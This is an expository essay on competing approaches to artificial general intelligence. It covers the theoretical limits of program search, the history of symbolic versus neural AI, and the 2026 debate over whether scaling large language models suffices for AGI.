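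For a given program, the factor 2ˡ stays the same however large the problem gets. Theorists often ignore such constants, and by that standard Levin's search is as fast as any method, but in practice the constant matters more than anything else. The table assumes a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps per second and a program that needs only 1,000 steps.

| Length of the program | Time the search may take |
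|---|---|
| 40 bits | A thousandth of a second |
| 60 bits | 19 minutes |
| 80 bits | 38 years |
| 100 bits | 40 million years |

A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text. A computer a million times faster would extend the search by only 20 bits, or two or three characters.

AIXItl, Hutter's computable version of AIXI, has the same problem, and it needs the full amount of computation again at every step. It considers only programs for which a proof of limited length shows that they never overestimate the reward they will earn, and it takes the action recommended by the program with the highest estimate.

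Practical methods shorten the search by using a guide to pick promising programs to try first. If the guide gives the right program a probability of one in a million, the search needs about a million attempts, however long the program is. The best entries in the ARC contests used an LLM as the guide. If a program of several thousand bits resembles programs people have written before, an LLM may write it in its first few attempts, while Levin's search would never reach it in practice.

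Much of the disagreement about method is therefore about where the guide should come from. It might come from human text, hand-written rules, simulated evolution or an agent's own experience. We can't use Levin's search or AIXItl to settle this, because their generality comes from working without a guide.

### The argument that learning human-like cognition is intractable

Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, try to rule out any method. They accept that human thinking may be a form of computation, but argue that creating human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the resources required grow impossibly fast as the problem gets larger.

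Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer working under very favorable conditions. She can draw error-free examples of human behavior, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. She can use any learning method that runs in a feasible amount of time. She must find a program, no longer than a set limit, that does noticeably better than chance at behaving as a person might. They prove that if some feasible method could always find such a program, efficient randomized algorithms would exist for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP have no such algorithm.

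The proof builds on an earlier result about two sources of labeled examples. A short program produces all the labels in the first source, while no short program can predict the labels in the second noticeably better than chance. Telling the two sources apart is at least as hard as any problem in NP. A method that always succeeded at the engineer's task could tell them apart, because it would find a useful program for the first source and could not find one for the second.

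Michael Guerzhoy replied in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning Is Intractable* (2024) that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about the distribution of the examples. The proof shows that no feasible method works for every distribution, but human behavior is one distribution, and nobody has shown that it is among the hard ones. Finding the shortest route through a set of points is also intractable in general, yet researchers have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points.

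Guerzhoy sees two barriers to repairing the proof. A repair would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the biases of the particular learning system. Every learning system finds some patterns more easily than others. A system whose biases suit human behavior may learn that behavior well and still fail on the artificial examples that make the general problem hard.

Guerzhoy's objection seems to defeat the broad conclusion. LLMs already predict what people write far better than chance, even though the same theorem would rule out a feasible method of doing this for every possible source of text. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that text is a small part of human behavior, and that predicting text well is not human cognition. That may be true, but their theorem doesn't establish it, because it only requires the engineer to do noticeably better than chance.

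At most, the theorem rules out reproducing human behavior with a learning procedure that would work equally well on any other kind of data. It doesn't apply to copying a brain in detail instead of learning from examples of behavior. It also doesn't apply to building a machine that can do most jobs or learn new games quickly, since such a machine need not behave like a person. A proof that ruled out AGI altogether would have to cover every definition and every method, and nobody has produced one.

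### Comparing architectures formally

Most theoretical results concern one design at a time, which makes it hard to tell what two designs have in common or whether a guarantee for one also holds for the other. In *Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib (2026) propose a common language for comparing designs, based on category theory, which studies mathematical structures through the mappings between them.

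One framework describes an architecture in three layers. The syntax specifies which modules exist and how they may connect, and the knowledge layer specifies how the system can represent and transform information. The constraints are conditions that any implementation must satisfy, such as a rule that it must choose the best available action. A car factory illustrates the first two layers. The axle has to go on before the wheels, but either a person or a robot can tighten the bolts. Similarly, two agents can perceive, infer, act and update in the same order but store completely different kinds of knowledge.

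In this framework, a concrete agent is one way of filling in an architecture, and a mapping between two architectures relates the agents built on them. Researchers could eventually use the framework to prove that one design is a special case of another, or that changing the modules preserves a useful property.

So far, de los Riscos and colleagues have applied their framework to four case studies: reinforcement learning, a causal version of it, AIXI, and schema-based learning, which organizes knowledge into reusable units. LLMs are not among them. The team has sketched one implementation, a simple reinforcement learner that stores its values in a table, but has yet to connect an architecture's formal properties to how well agents perform in tests. Until someone does, researchers can use the framework to describe how two designs differ, but not to tell which is more likely to produce a generally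 competent machine.

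## Why no single method won agreement before large language models

Theory leaves open which design would lead to a general machine, so researchers had to find out by building systems. They worked on this for half a century before large language models, and their results did not lead them to agree on one design.

### One aim and four plans

In 1955, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues asked the Rockefeller Foundation to pay for ten people to study AI for two months at Dartmouth College. They wanted machines to use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. Their application, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, was based on the conjecture that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. It gave no method for finding these descriptions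 and let participants propose their own topics.

The four organizers attached their own research plans, which had little in common. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wanted to study how to compute reliably with unreliable parts, and to match simple models of the brain to simple environments and then make both more complex. Marvin Minsky planned a machine that would learn by trial and error and build an internal model of its surroundings, where it could test solutions before acting. That internal model is close to the world models that LeCun proposed in 2022. Nathaniel Rochester of IBM hoped to make a machine original by adding carefully guided randomness. John McCarthy wanted an artificial language in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to itself, as people do in English.

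Rochester saw two ways to reach his goal. He could find out how the brain produces original ideas and copy the process, or he could choose a class of problems that require originality and try to write a program that solved them. He thought either approach would probably succeed eventually, but he couldn't tell which would be quicker.

The workshop did not combine these plans. In *The Dartmouth Workshop* (2006), McCarthy recalls that the foundation gave only half the money, but he mainly blames the participants' attachment to their own research. They came at different times and stayed for different periods. In an earlier recollection, *The Dartmouth Conference* (1987), he wrote, "There was no real joint work." Allen Newell and Herbert Simon attended for only a few days but impressed everyone with the Logic Theory Machine, a program that proved theorems by manipulating symbols. The journal's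 summary of Minsky's survey of the field, *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (1961), described "many varied and independent efforts".

Fifty years after the workshop, McCarthy still saw much the same choice that Rochester had described. Some researchers imitated the nervous system, while others started from the problems that anything with goals faces in the world. Neither group had achieved human-level AI, and McCarthy knew of no well-accepted plan for doing so.

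### The perceptrons controversy

The best-documented dispute between these two groups concerned the perceptron, a neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the late 1950s. In its simplest form, a perceptron multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds the results, and outputs yes if the sum exceeds a threshold. When the output is wrong, a training rule adjusts the weights.

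A perceptron of this kind can't learn to tell whether exactly one of two switches is on. Suppose its weights are *w*₁ and *w*₂ and its threshold is *t*. When both switches are off, the sum is 0 and the answer should be no, so *t* must be at least 0. When only one switch is on, the answer should be yes, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each exceed *t*. But then *w*₁ + *w*₂ exceeds 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the perceptron will wrongly answer yes when both switches are on.

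An extra layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one switch is on, another detects that both are, and a final unit outputs yes if the first is active and the second is not. However, nobody at the time had a good general way to train the middle units.

In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Seymour Papert proved more general limits on machines with a single layer of adjustable weights. For example, if each of a machine's detectors covers only a small part of an image, the machine can't determine whether the number of dots is odd or even, or whether a figure is in one piece. They had no such proof for machines with more layers, only a pessimistic intuition. Olazaran's *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (1991) shows that many people nevertheless took the book as proof that the whole neural approach was a dead end. David Block, who had worked with Rosenblatt,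 objected in 1970 that the single-layer machine was only a temporary step and that the potential of more complex perceptrons was mostly unexplored.

Block's reply had little effect. By then, Olazaran explains, symbolic AI had its own institutions and the support of ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Two other leading groups had already given up on neural networks. In a 1996 article, Olazaran argues that the official account of the debate grew out of the rise of symbolic AI and helped legitimize it. When Newell and Simon defended their symbol system hypothesis in 1976, they also counted the absence of specific competing hypotheses as evidence for it, but that is weak evidence if researchers pursuing alternatives had run out of money and colleagues.

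Olazaran also holds that technical superiority cannot explain why one side wins a scientific controversy, because the controversy itself decides which side is superior. This seems too strong in this case. Networks with several layers really were hard to train in 1969, and neural networks returned in the late 1980s, after researchers had found a practical training method called back-propagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. If only alliances and rhetoric had mattered, this timing would be a coincidence. Olazaran's history better supports the more modest conclusion that a sound result about one type of machine helped to end most work on other types to which it did not apply.

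### Narrow problems and the revival

As ambitious projects such as the General Problem Solver disappointed, most researchers turned to specialized problems. This made the argument about method less pressing, because anyone can check whether a chess program wins, whatever method it uses. McCarthy counted such programs among the field's greatest successes but observed that a chess program does not know it is a chess program.

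Wang dates the return of interest in general-purpose systems to about 2004 to 2007, when calls for them came from both inside and outside mainstream AI. Ronald Brachman used his 2005 presidential address to the main American AI association to argue for combining the separate parts of AI. The goal had become respectable again, but its supporters still disagreed about how to reach it. In books from this period, Ray Kurzweil expected researchers to learn how intelligence works by taking the brain as their model, while Minsky described the mind as a large collection of different ways of thinking.

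### Two maps of the field

In a 2014 survey, Goertzel sorted designs for AGI into four families. *Symbolic* designs reason with explicit statements. *Emergentist* designs consist of many simple units, such as artificial neurons, and their makers expect higher abilities to emerge from the units' interactions. *Hybrid* designs, such as Goertzel's own CogPrime, combine these two approaches. *Universalist* designs start from a program, such as AIXI, that would be ideal with unlimited computing power, and their makers look for a version that real computers can run.

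Wang's map describes the order in which a team works rather than what the system is made of.

| Strategy | What the team does | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hybrid | Develops separate functions with different techniques, then connects them | The techniques may be incompatible |
| Integrated | Designs an overall architecture, then builds modules to fit it | Separating, specifying and coordinating the functions |
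| Unified | Builds a core system with one technique, then extends it | The technique may not be versatile enough |

Goertzel and Wang use the word "hybrid" differently. If a team planned a complete architecture and then filled it with a logic program and a neural network, Goertzel would call the result hybrid and Wang would call it integrated. Individual systems can also be hard to classify. A summary of Goertzel's categories on the blog of the book *Virtual Humans* lists ACT-R as symbolic, but the project describes it as hybrid. Florka's *Competing Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* divides the approaches into two broad categories. These classifications help readers navigate the field, but they don't show that it has a fixed number of natural divisions.

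### One question, two methods

A common-sense question shows how differently two of these families work. It comes from *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2011) and is based on a test psychologists give to young children. Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam watches. Sam leaves the room, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam comes back, where does Sam think the ball is?

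The symbolic project Cyc would approach this through its store of hand-written knowledge, for which its founders expected to need at least a million facts. To answer this question, a program of this type would need rules such as these:

1. Someone who sees a person put an object in a place believes that the object is there.
2. People keep a belief until they learn something that contradicts it.
3. Someone outside a room does not see what happens inside it.

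The program infers from rule 1 that Sam believed the ball was in the red box, and from rule 3 that he did not see Ben move it. Rule 2 then implies that he still thinks it is in the red box. The program can also list these steps as its reasons.

If the program learns that the door is made of glass, it should withdraw its conclusion. Standard logic does not allow this, because adding a premise never removes a conclusion. Reasoning that does allow it is called nonmonotonic. McCarthy thought human-level logical AI would need such reasoning, and wrote in 2006 that nobody had found a sufficiently general way of doing it.

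A neural approach needs no rules about belief. A researcher collects thousands of similar stories with the correct answers and trains a network to give each box a score. If the red box is correct but the network gives it 0.3 and the blue box 0.7, the training procedure slightly adjusts the network's connections so that the red box scores higher next time. After enough stories, the network answers correctly.

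The network may have learned only to name the first box mentioned, though, which is always right if Sam leaves the room in every training story. It would then fail when Sam stays and watches. The researcher can add stories like that, just as a Cyc programmer can add facts about glass, but neither knows how many more cases they will need. Each can easily see the other's difficulty as fundamental and think their own only requires more work.

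### The attempt at a shared roadmap

Adams and his eleven co-authors, who included Goertzel and Joscha Bach, wanted to give the field a common goal and a shared understanding of what lay ahead. Their paper came out of a workshop at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. They thought that, apart from the technical and theoretical problems, the greatest obstacle to progress was that researchers had no common framework for collaborating and comparing results.

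A technology roadmap usually shows a single series of milestones from a known starting point to a desired result. Adams and colleagues had no agreed starting point or result, so they drew a landscape that researchers could cross by different routes. They based its two axes on theories of child development. One follows the psychologist Jean Piaget's stages, from an infant's perception and movement to an adult's reasoning about hypothetical events. The other follows Lev Vygotsky's account of how children learn through other people and their culture.

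Adams and colleagues then placed scenarios on the landscape, each combining tasks with an environment. A system might learn unfamiliar video games, attend a preschool as a robot or virtual character, or work through a primary school's reading curriculum. It might retell a story as a film, or join a high-school class as an avatar. In the "Wozniak test", named after a co-founder of Apple, a robot has to enter a stranger's home, find the kitchen and make coffee. The paper counts seven scenarios and describes these six separately. Its map also shows a goal taken from Nilsson, a system that can learn any of the jobs people do.

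Adams and colleagues deliberately did not say which abilities should come first. Researchers in deep learning and developmental robotics often start with perception and movement, while those who use logic usually find it easier to start with language and inference. Any fixed order would have favored one of these groups. For the same reason, they doubted that a single competition could cover the full range of abilities. Its organizers would have to decide which tasks mattered most.

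Adams and colleagues agreed on Nilsson's goal, at least as a practical target. As a provisional starting point, they adapted a list from John Laird and Robert Wray of eight characteristics of suitable environments, tasks and agents, and twelve requirements for architectures. The original list required a fixed structure for all tasks. They replaced this with the requirement that new tasks should not need reprogramming, so that a system could change its own structure as it developed.

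But Adams and colleagues kept the requirement that the system "realize a symbol system". Read strictly, this would exclude many neural networks, as Newell and Simon's hypothesis would, even though the group wanted a roadmap that was friendly to existing approaches, including deep learning. Their requirements therefore included at least the language of one method, although they were trying hard not to favor any.

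Their measure of progress was equally provisional. A system that did well, in several scenarios, on tasks covering a quarter of the 14 areas of ability would represent "interesting AGI progress". Covering half would be very substantial progress, and covering 90% would be "almost there". They admitted that there was no obvious way to make this measure precise.

### Different goals and missing tests

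Wang attributes the lack of agreement to researchers pursuing different objectives under one name. The history partly supports him. Newell, whom Olazaran quotes, recalled that in the early 1960s everyone interested in mechanical accounts of the mind went to the same conferences, though they differed on several separate issues, such as whether to use symbols or continuous quantities, and whether to study problem solving or recognition. By about 1965, these issues had merged into one. The symbolic researchers studied problem solving and drew on psychology, while their rivals studied recognition and learning and drew on the physiology of the brain, so choosing a method usually meant taking on a set of problems as well.

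People who shared an objective also disagreed about method, so different objectives cannot fully explain the lack of agreement. The roadmap group accepted Nilsson's goal but could not agree on how to reach it, and in 1955 Rochester had seen two ways to reach a single aim.

The disagreement probably persisted because no accepted test could rule out a method. Goertzel wrote in 2014 that it may be fairly easy to recognize human-level AGI once it exists, for instance if a robot can graduate from a university, but that measures of partial progress were controversial. If every design fails the graduation test, the results can't show which is closest to passing. Many designs also weren't ready for a serious test. Goertzel and Yu, in *From here to AGI*, describe the field's complex architectures as "partially implemented and inadequately tested".

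An accepted test can lead a field to adopt one method, as happened in image recognition. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, programs had to identify the objects in photographs, and a neural network had an error rate of about 15%, against 26% for the runner-up. Within a few years, nearly everyone in the field had switched to neural networks. Researchers agreed on what counted as an error, so they could compare methods without first agreeing on a theory of vision.

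Researchers can always explain away a bad result. Marvin Denicoff, who managed research funding at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran he had often heard people say they would have succeeded with one more year or one more million dollars. The ImageNet result persuaded people partly because rival groups had accepted the test before they knew who would win.

### Partial successes

Each approach also did something well, so it was reasonable for the people working on it to continue. In the 1950s, symbolic programs proved theorems, while Arthur Samuel's checkers program improved through learning. Later, Deep Blue won at chess by searching enormous numbers of positions, and IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* by combining many techniques.

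Such successes didn't persuade the other researchers, because nobody could tell how far the methods would extend. Adams and colleagues note that Watson would have needed substantial reprogramming to work in health care or a call center. They also quote Laird and Wray's warning that an architecture that meets some of the requirements for AGI may be impossible to extend to the rest without losing the capabilities it already has.

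Partial success explains why researchers stayed with a method better than it explains why they chose it. AIXI attracted followers even though nobody could run it, and its appeal as a mathematical ideal kept them interested.

### Hardware and money

In a 2020 essay, the computer scientist Sara Hooker introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her main example is neural networks, which lost out for a long time. They need huge numbers of simple multiplications that can run in parallel, but ordinary processors did them mostly one after another, and the popular AI programming languages, Lisp and Prolog, were designed for manipulating symbols.

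Special hardware would have been expensive. One commenter on the online essay *The Perceptron Controversy* explains that an ordinary computer reuses one small arithmetic circuit for every step of a program, while a parallel network needs silicon for all its connections. Graphics chips, developed for video games, later made parallel arithmetic cheap. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, a group at Stanford and NVIDIA trained a network of similar size on three machines with graphics chips.

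Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. The fastest computer of 1969 could do around ten million a second, so the same training would have taken it about a billion years. Even if Block had won the argument with Minsky and Papert, Rosenblatt could not have demonstrated a network trained on that scale. McCarthy and colleagues had written in 1955 that the major obstacle was people's inability to write programs that made full use of the machines, rather than a lack of machine capacity, but this turned out to be wrong for neural networks.

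Some approaches also received more money than others. The growth of American research funding slowed from about 1965, and an amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget limited it to funding research with direct military relevance. One of Rosenblatt's colleagues at Cornell described him as a victim of this amendment. But Denicoff recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before *Perceptrons* appeared, because he was not promising large practical benefits. Denicoff thought it "too easy an answer" to say that more money would have brought greater progress.

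Hardware and funding explain why particular methods lost, but on their own they should have led researchers to agree on whichever method won, as nearly happened with symbolic AI in the 1970s. They help explain why disagreement lasted mainly because hardware and funding changed. Researchers whose method had lost could reasonably hope that cheaper chips or a new sponsor would reverse the result, as happened with neural networks.

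### Whether the field lacked a paradigm

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), Thomas Kuhn argued that researchers in a mature science work within a paradigm. They take certain past achievements as models for which problems to work on and what a good solution looks like. Before a field has its first paradigm, rival schools compete, and each has to build from its own foundations. Kuhn wrote that in the early eighteenth century there were almost as many views about electricity as there were important experimenters. This description fits AGI research well. Adams and colleagues write that their field has "nearly as many different AGI architectures as there are researchers".

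The history of AI as a whole fits Kuhn's account less well. Symbolic AI had many features of a paradigm by the 1970s, including model programs, standard problems and institutions that trained newcomers. Kuhn expected the losing schools to fade away once a paradigm was established, but neural networks came back. Saying that the field had no paradigm also describes the disagreement more than it explains it, because it leaves open why no achievement persuaded everyone.

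Wang contrasts AI with other sciences, where supporters of rival paradigms supposedly work on the same problems. This contrast may come partly from the way scientists write their own history. In a passage Olazaran quotes, Kuhn explains that scientists rewrite their textbooks after every revolution, and that the new textbooks make earlier researchers seem to have worked on the same fixed set of problems. Someone who compares the open disagreements in AI with the tidy history in a physics textbook will therefore exaggerate the difference.

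Engineers also probably do not need this kind of agreement. Of roughly 4,200 cars built in the United States in 1900, about 1,700 ran on steam, 1,600 on electricity and 900 on gasoline. Their makers had no common theory of the ideal engine, but buyers could compare price, range and reliability, and gasoline soon took over. Electric cars became serious competitors again a century later, when batteries had improved. Power companies still use coal, gas, nuclear and solar plants, because they can compare the cost of a unit of electricity from each. McCarthy similarly thought it silly to propose that AI researchers abandon either of the two main approaches and put all their resources into the other.

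Wang and Goertzel say that AGI research has both an engineering goal and a scientific one, which is to understand general intelligence and how it depends on a system's structure and environment. Agreement matters more for the scientific goal, because a scientist would want to know what several unrelated working designs have in common, while an engineer can be satisfied that they all work. For the engineering goal, the lack of agreement was a less serious problem than the lack of a measure, like range or price, that would have let supporters of different designs see which of their unfinished machines was ahead.

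## Whether large language models are now the agreed method

LLMs have come closer to ending the disagreement than any earlier design. One family of systems can now hold a conversation, write software, prove theorems and learn unfamiliar games. People who conclude from this that researchers have settled on a method may be making any of three claims. *Dominance* is the claim that most of the money and talent in AI goes to LLMs. *Inclusion* is the claim that the first AGI will contain an LLM, or something descended from one. *Sufficiency* is the claim that developers can reach AGI by training LLMs further and scaling them, which means using more computation, data and parameters in much the same design.

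The dominance of LLMs in AI research doesn't imply that the first AGI will include one or that LLMs are enough to produce AGI. Symbolic AI dominated the 1970s without leading to AGI. The first AGI might include an LLM but also need a kind of memory that nobody has invented. It's also possible that LLMs are enough but another design reaches AGI first.

Hardly anyone disputes that large language models are the dominant approach. In February 2026, Anthropic, which builds them, raised $30 billion. A month later, a company LeCun founded to develop world models raised about $1 billion, which made it one of the best-funded companies pursuing an alternative to LLMs.

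### Who thinks LLMs are enough

In November 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an audience in Cambridge that AGI would need another breakthrough and that pushing LLMs further would probably not be enough. In January 2025, he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident "we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it." Between the two statements, OpenAI had released its first reasoning models, LLMs trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Whether Altman had changed his mind about LLMs or thought the breakthrough had arrived depends on whether that training counts as a new method. He has since called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

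Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has been more consistent. In a podcast interview in February 2026, he said he still believed a hypothesis he wrote down in 2017 and called the "big blob of compute". It holds that clever techniques matter little compared with a few inputs, including computing power, the amount and breadth of data, the length of training, and an objective that keeps producing improvements as training grows. He thinks reinforcement learning fits this hypothesis as well as text prediction does. This breadth makes his version of sufficiency easier to defend, but it is hardly about language models any more. A robot that learned only by trial and error would also fit the hypothesis, as long as more computation kept improving the robot.

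Agüera y Arcas, by contrast, credits language itself with making LLMs general, and told Musser that it is an "AGI-complete" task. Musser points out that language does not play this role in people, who can lose it through brain damage and still do mathematics, play chess and compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that LLMs don't separate language from reasoning so cleanly, and that they can use other software where they are weak. The brain-damage cases show that a mind can reason without language, so language may not be the only route to general intelligence, but they don't show that it is a bad route.

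### What the critics reject

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks scaling up large language models will not be enough to reach artificial general intelligence. In a November 2025 interview, he described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said the field was returning to an age of research, but with much bigger computers. He doubted that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He thought the underlying problem was that models generalize far worse than people. He compared them to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but may well have a less successful career than a classmate who practiced for 100 hours.

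David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argued in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that human data can't take a system far beyond what people already know. They want agents that learn from the results of their own actions over months or years. One of their examples is AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, which started from about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning. But AlphaProof is built around a pretrained language model, so it is at least as good an example of extending LLMs as of replacing them. Sutton also seems to reject including LLMs. He said in September 2025 that they imitate people and have no goal in the world by which to judge whether an action was right, and he doubted they were a good starting point for learning from experience.

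LeCun is closest to Sutton, since he thinks predicting text cannot give a machine a usable model of the physical world. Chollet, Marcus and Goertzel give neural networks a larger role. Chollet would use a neural network to guide a search for programs, and Marcus wants to combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules. Goertzel has long regarded LLMs as a possible component of an AGI but not its core, and he told Musser that GPT-6 Astra still lacked a creative spark.

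The critics agree that LLMs are not enough, but on little else. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton warned that general methods that use more computation repeatedly outperform methods with human knowledge built in. Marcus wants to build in the kind of structure that Sutton warned against. If LLMs stopped improving, the field might therefore return to several competing methods instead of agreeing on a replacement.

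### The 2025 survey of AI researchers

According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76% of respondents to a survey thought that scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. This is the best-known figure for what researchers in general believe. A panel of 24 researchers ran the survey for a report published in March 2025 by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% corporate research. About a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

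The question was about "current AI approaches" in general, although the headline mentions only language models. It is also unclear whether "scaling up" includes new kinds of training. A respondent who thought no combination of existing techniques would be enough could give the same answer as one who thought only that bigger models would not be enough.

The 76% figure is probably based on well under 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. About 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on robots and other embodied systems. Most respondents worked at universities, which rarely have the hardware to train a leading model. Working there may have made them less informed about what the next models would do, but it also gave them less of a stake in the answer.

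Of those who answered the question on reasoning, 62% estimated that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. This estimate is hard to interpret because an LLM that writes, runs and corrects a program uses both a neural network and symbols, and nobody has a rule for deciding how much of the result to credit to each.

The survey records what researchers thought when reasoning models were only months old, so it is not evidence of what they think now. Sarma and colleagues had little to replace it with when they reviewed AGI forecasts in early 2026, since the latest large survey of AI experts was still the one from 2023. They found that different definitions explain only part of the disagreement. People with similar training in the same organization often reach very different conclusions from the same data.

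### What the evidence from 2026 adds

#### Faster progress in pretraining

Sutskever told a conference in December 2024 that pretraining as researchers knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. OpenAI's figures show no sign of that in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the AI evaluation organization METR, examined the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computation and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

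The difference in speed matters because Pachocki expects new abilities to appear at particular losses. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in a range whose middle is 0.69. Reducing the loss from 0.76 to 0.69 would take about three years at the old rate and five months at the new one.

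But the new rate may not last. *gw's Shortform* (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that Brockman described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If OpenAI fixed its problems, applied a backlog of improvements and used computing capacity it already had, the sudden drop was a one-time catch-up. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test data are limited. The data also come from OpenAI's own code, so a model could improve on them by getting better specifically at code.

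Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two indexes of what models can do also show no similar acceleration. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. For example, a model might predict each token better than its predecessor does but gain less from reasoning at length.

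The acceleration shows that developers had not exhausted the gains from pretraining, but it is weak evidence that LLMs are enough to reach AGI. Their loss on a fixed sample of code could keep falling even if they lacked some necessary ability, such as learning from a year on the job.

#### Mathematical proofs

The mathematical results of 2026 are better evidence, because they are achievements and not just improvements on a scale. Genewein and colleagues list several. One is a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations with an added outside force can become infinite in finite time. Another is a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits the speedups that quantum computers can achieve. This proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI also produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in a single batch.

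These results count against the old complaint that LLMs can only recombine their training text, unless "recombine" is defined broadly enough to include what mathematicians do. They also make it harder to argue that LLMs lack all creativity, although Goertzel's remark was about Astra and some of the proofs came from stronger models.

But mathematics suits reinforcement learning unusually well. A program like Lean can check millions of attempted proofs, so a system can practice without a person judging each one. By contrast, a town council that closes a school may not know for ten years whether it was right, and it can't practice the decision repeatedly. The proofs show that LLMs with further training can reach the research frontier where success is easy to check. It remains open whether they can do as well on tasks where success is hard to check, and most definitions of AGI include many such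 tasks.

#### Forecasts of automated AI research

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean roughly that a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than do without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will surpass top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

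Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic is making progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large effect by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model.

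They obtained similar dates with several other methods, ranging from February 2027 to mid-2028, but they call their analysis of why the earlier model failed highly preliminary. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had barely changed. The forecasts changed substantially in the following three months, and they could change back.

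The speedup may also have a simpler cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread running since 2024, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that the slope of each company's capability trend roughly doubled once, in 2024 for OpenAI and in late 2025 for Anthropic. Both changes might come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic would have adopted later. If so, the faster pace would not show that AI is accelerating its own development.

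Even if the forecasts are right, they don't establish that LLMs are sufficient for AGI in the usual sense, because automated researchers might reach it by inventing a design that replaces LLMs. LLMs would then be sufficient only for the research that leads to AGI. Someone can therefore expect AGI by 2028 and still agree with LeCun that LLMs are the wrong architecture.

### The gaps that critics still name

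#### Learning after deployment

The connections in an LLM normally stop changing when its training ends. The Decoder reports that in 2025 the AAAI panel considered this a basic limitation, along with weak long-term planning and no structured memory for past events. Developers have since found partial substitutes, such as having a system keep notes and read them before its next task. On ARC-AGI-3, an LLM with a good enough harness learned unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do.

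Notes work best for knowledge that someone can write down. A new accountant could work from a file listing which clients pay late, but it would be harder to write down how to tell from a client's tone that something is wrong. Test-time training, which many ARC entries use, is closer to what critics want. To learn a job this way, a system would have to keep adjusting its connections for months without damaging its older skills.

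#### Learning from less data

Bach objects that today's systems need the whole internet. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than people and would have read far less, but would still learn and reason better.

LeCun often calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much visual data, in bytes, as the text used to train a large language model contains, which complicates this complaint. The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes a second, for a total of about 10¹⁴ bytes. But the child's data are of a different kind, and the child's own actions helped determine what they were. LeCun concludes that machines should learn from video and action. One could equally conclude that an intelligent system needs an enormous amount of some kind of data.

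Critics should also distinguish the data a system needs over its lifetime from the data it needs for one new task. GPT-6 Astra trained on far more text than anyone could read, but it then learned a new game in about as few moves as a person needs. Chollet's formula would still count that training against the model, though an employer who needs someone to learn a new job quickly would not.

#### Physical skill

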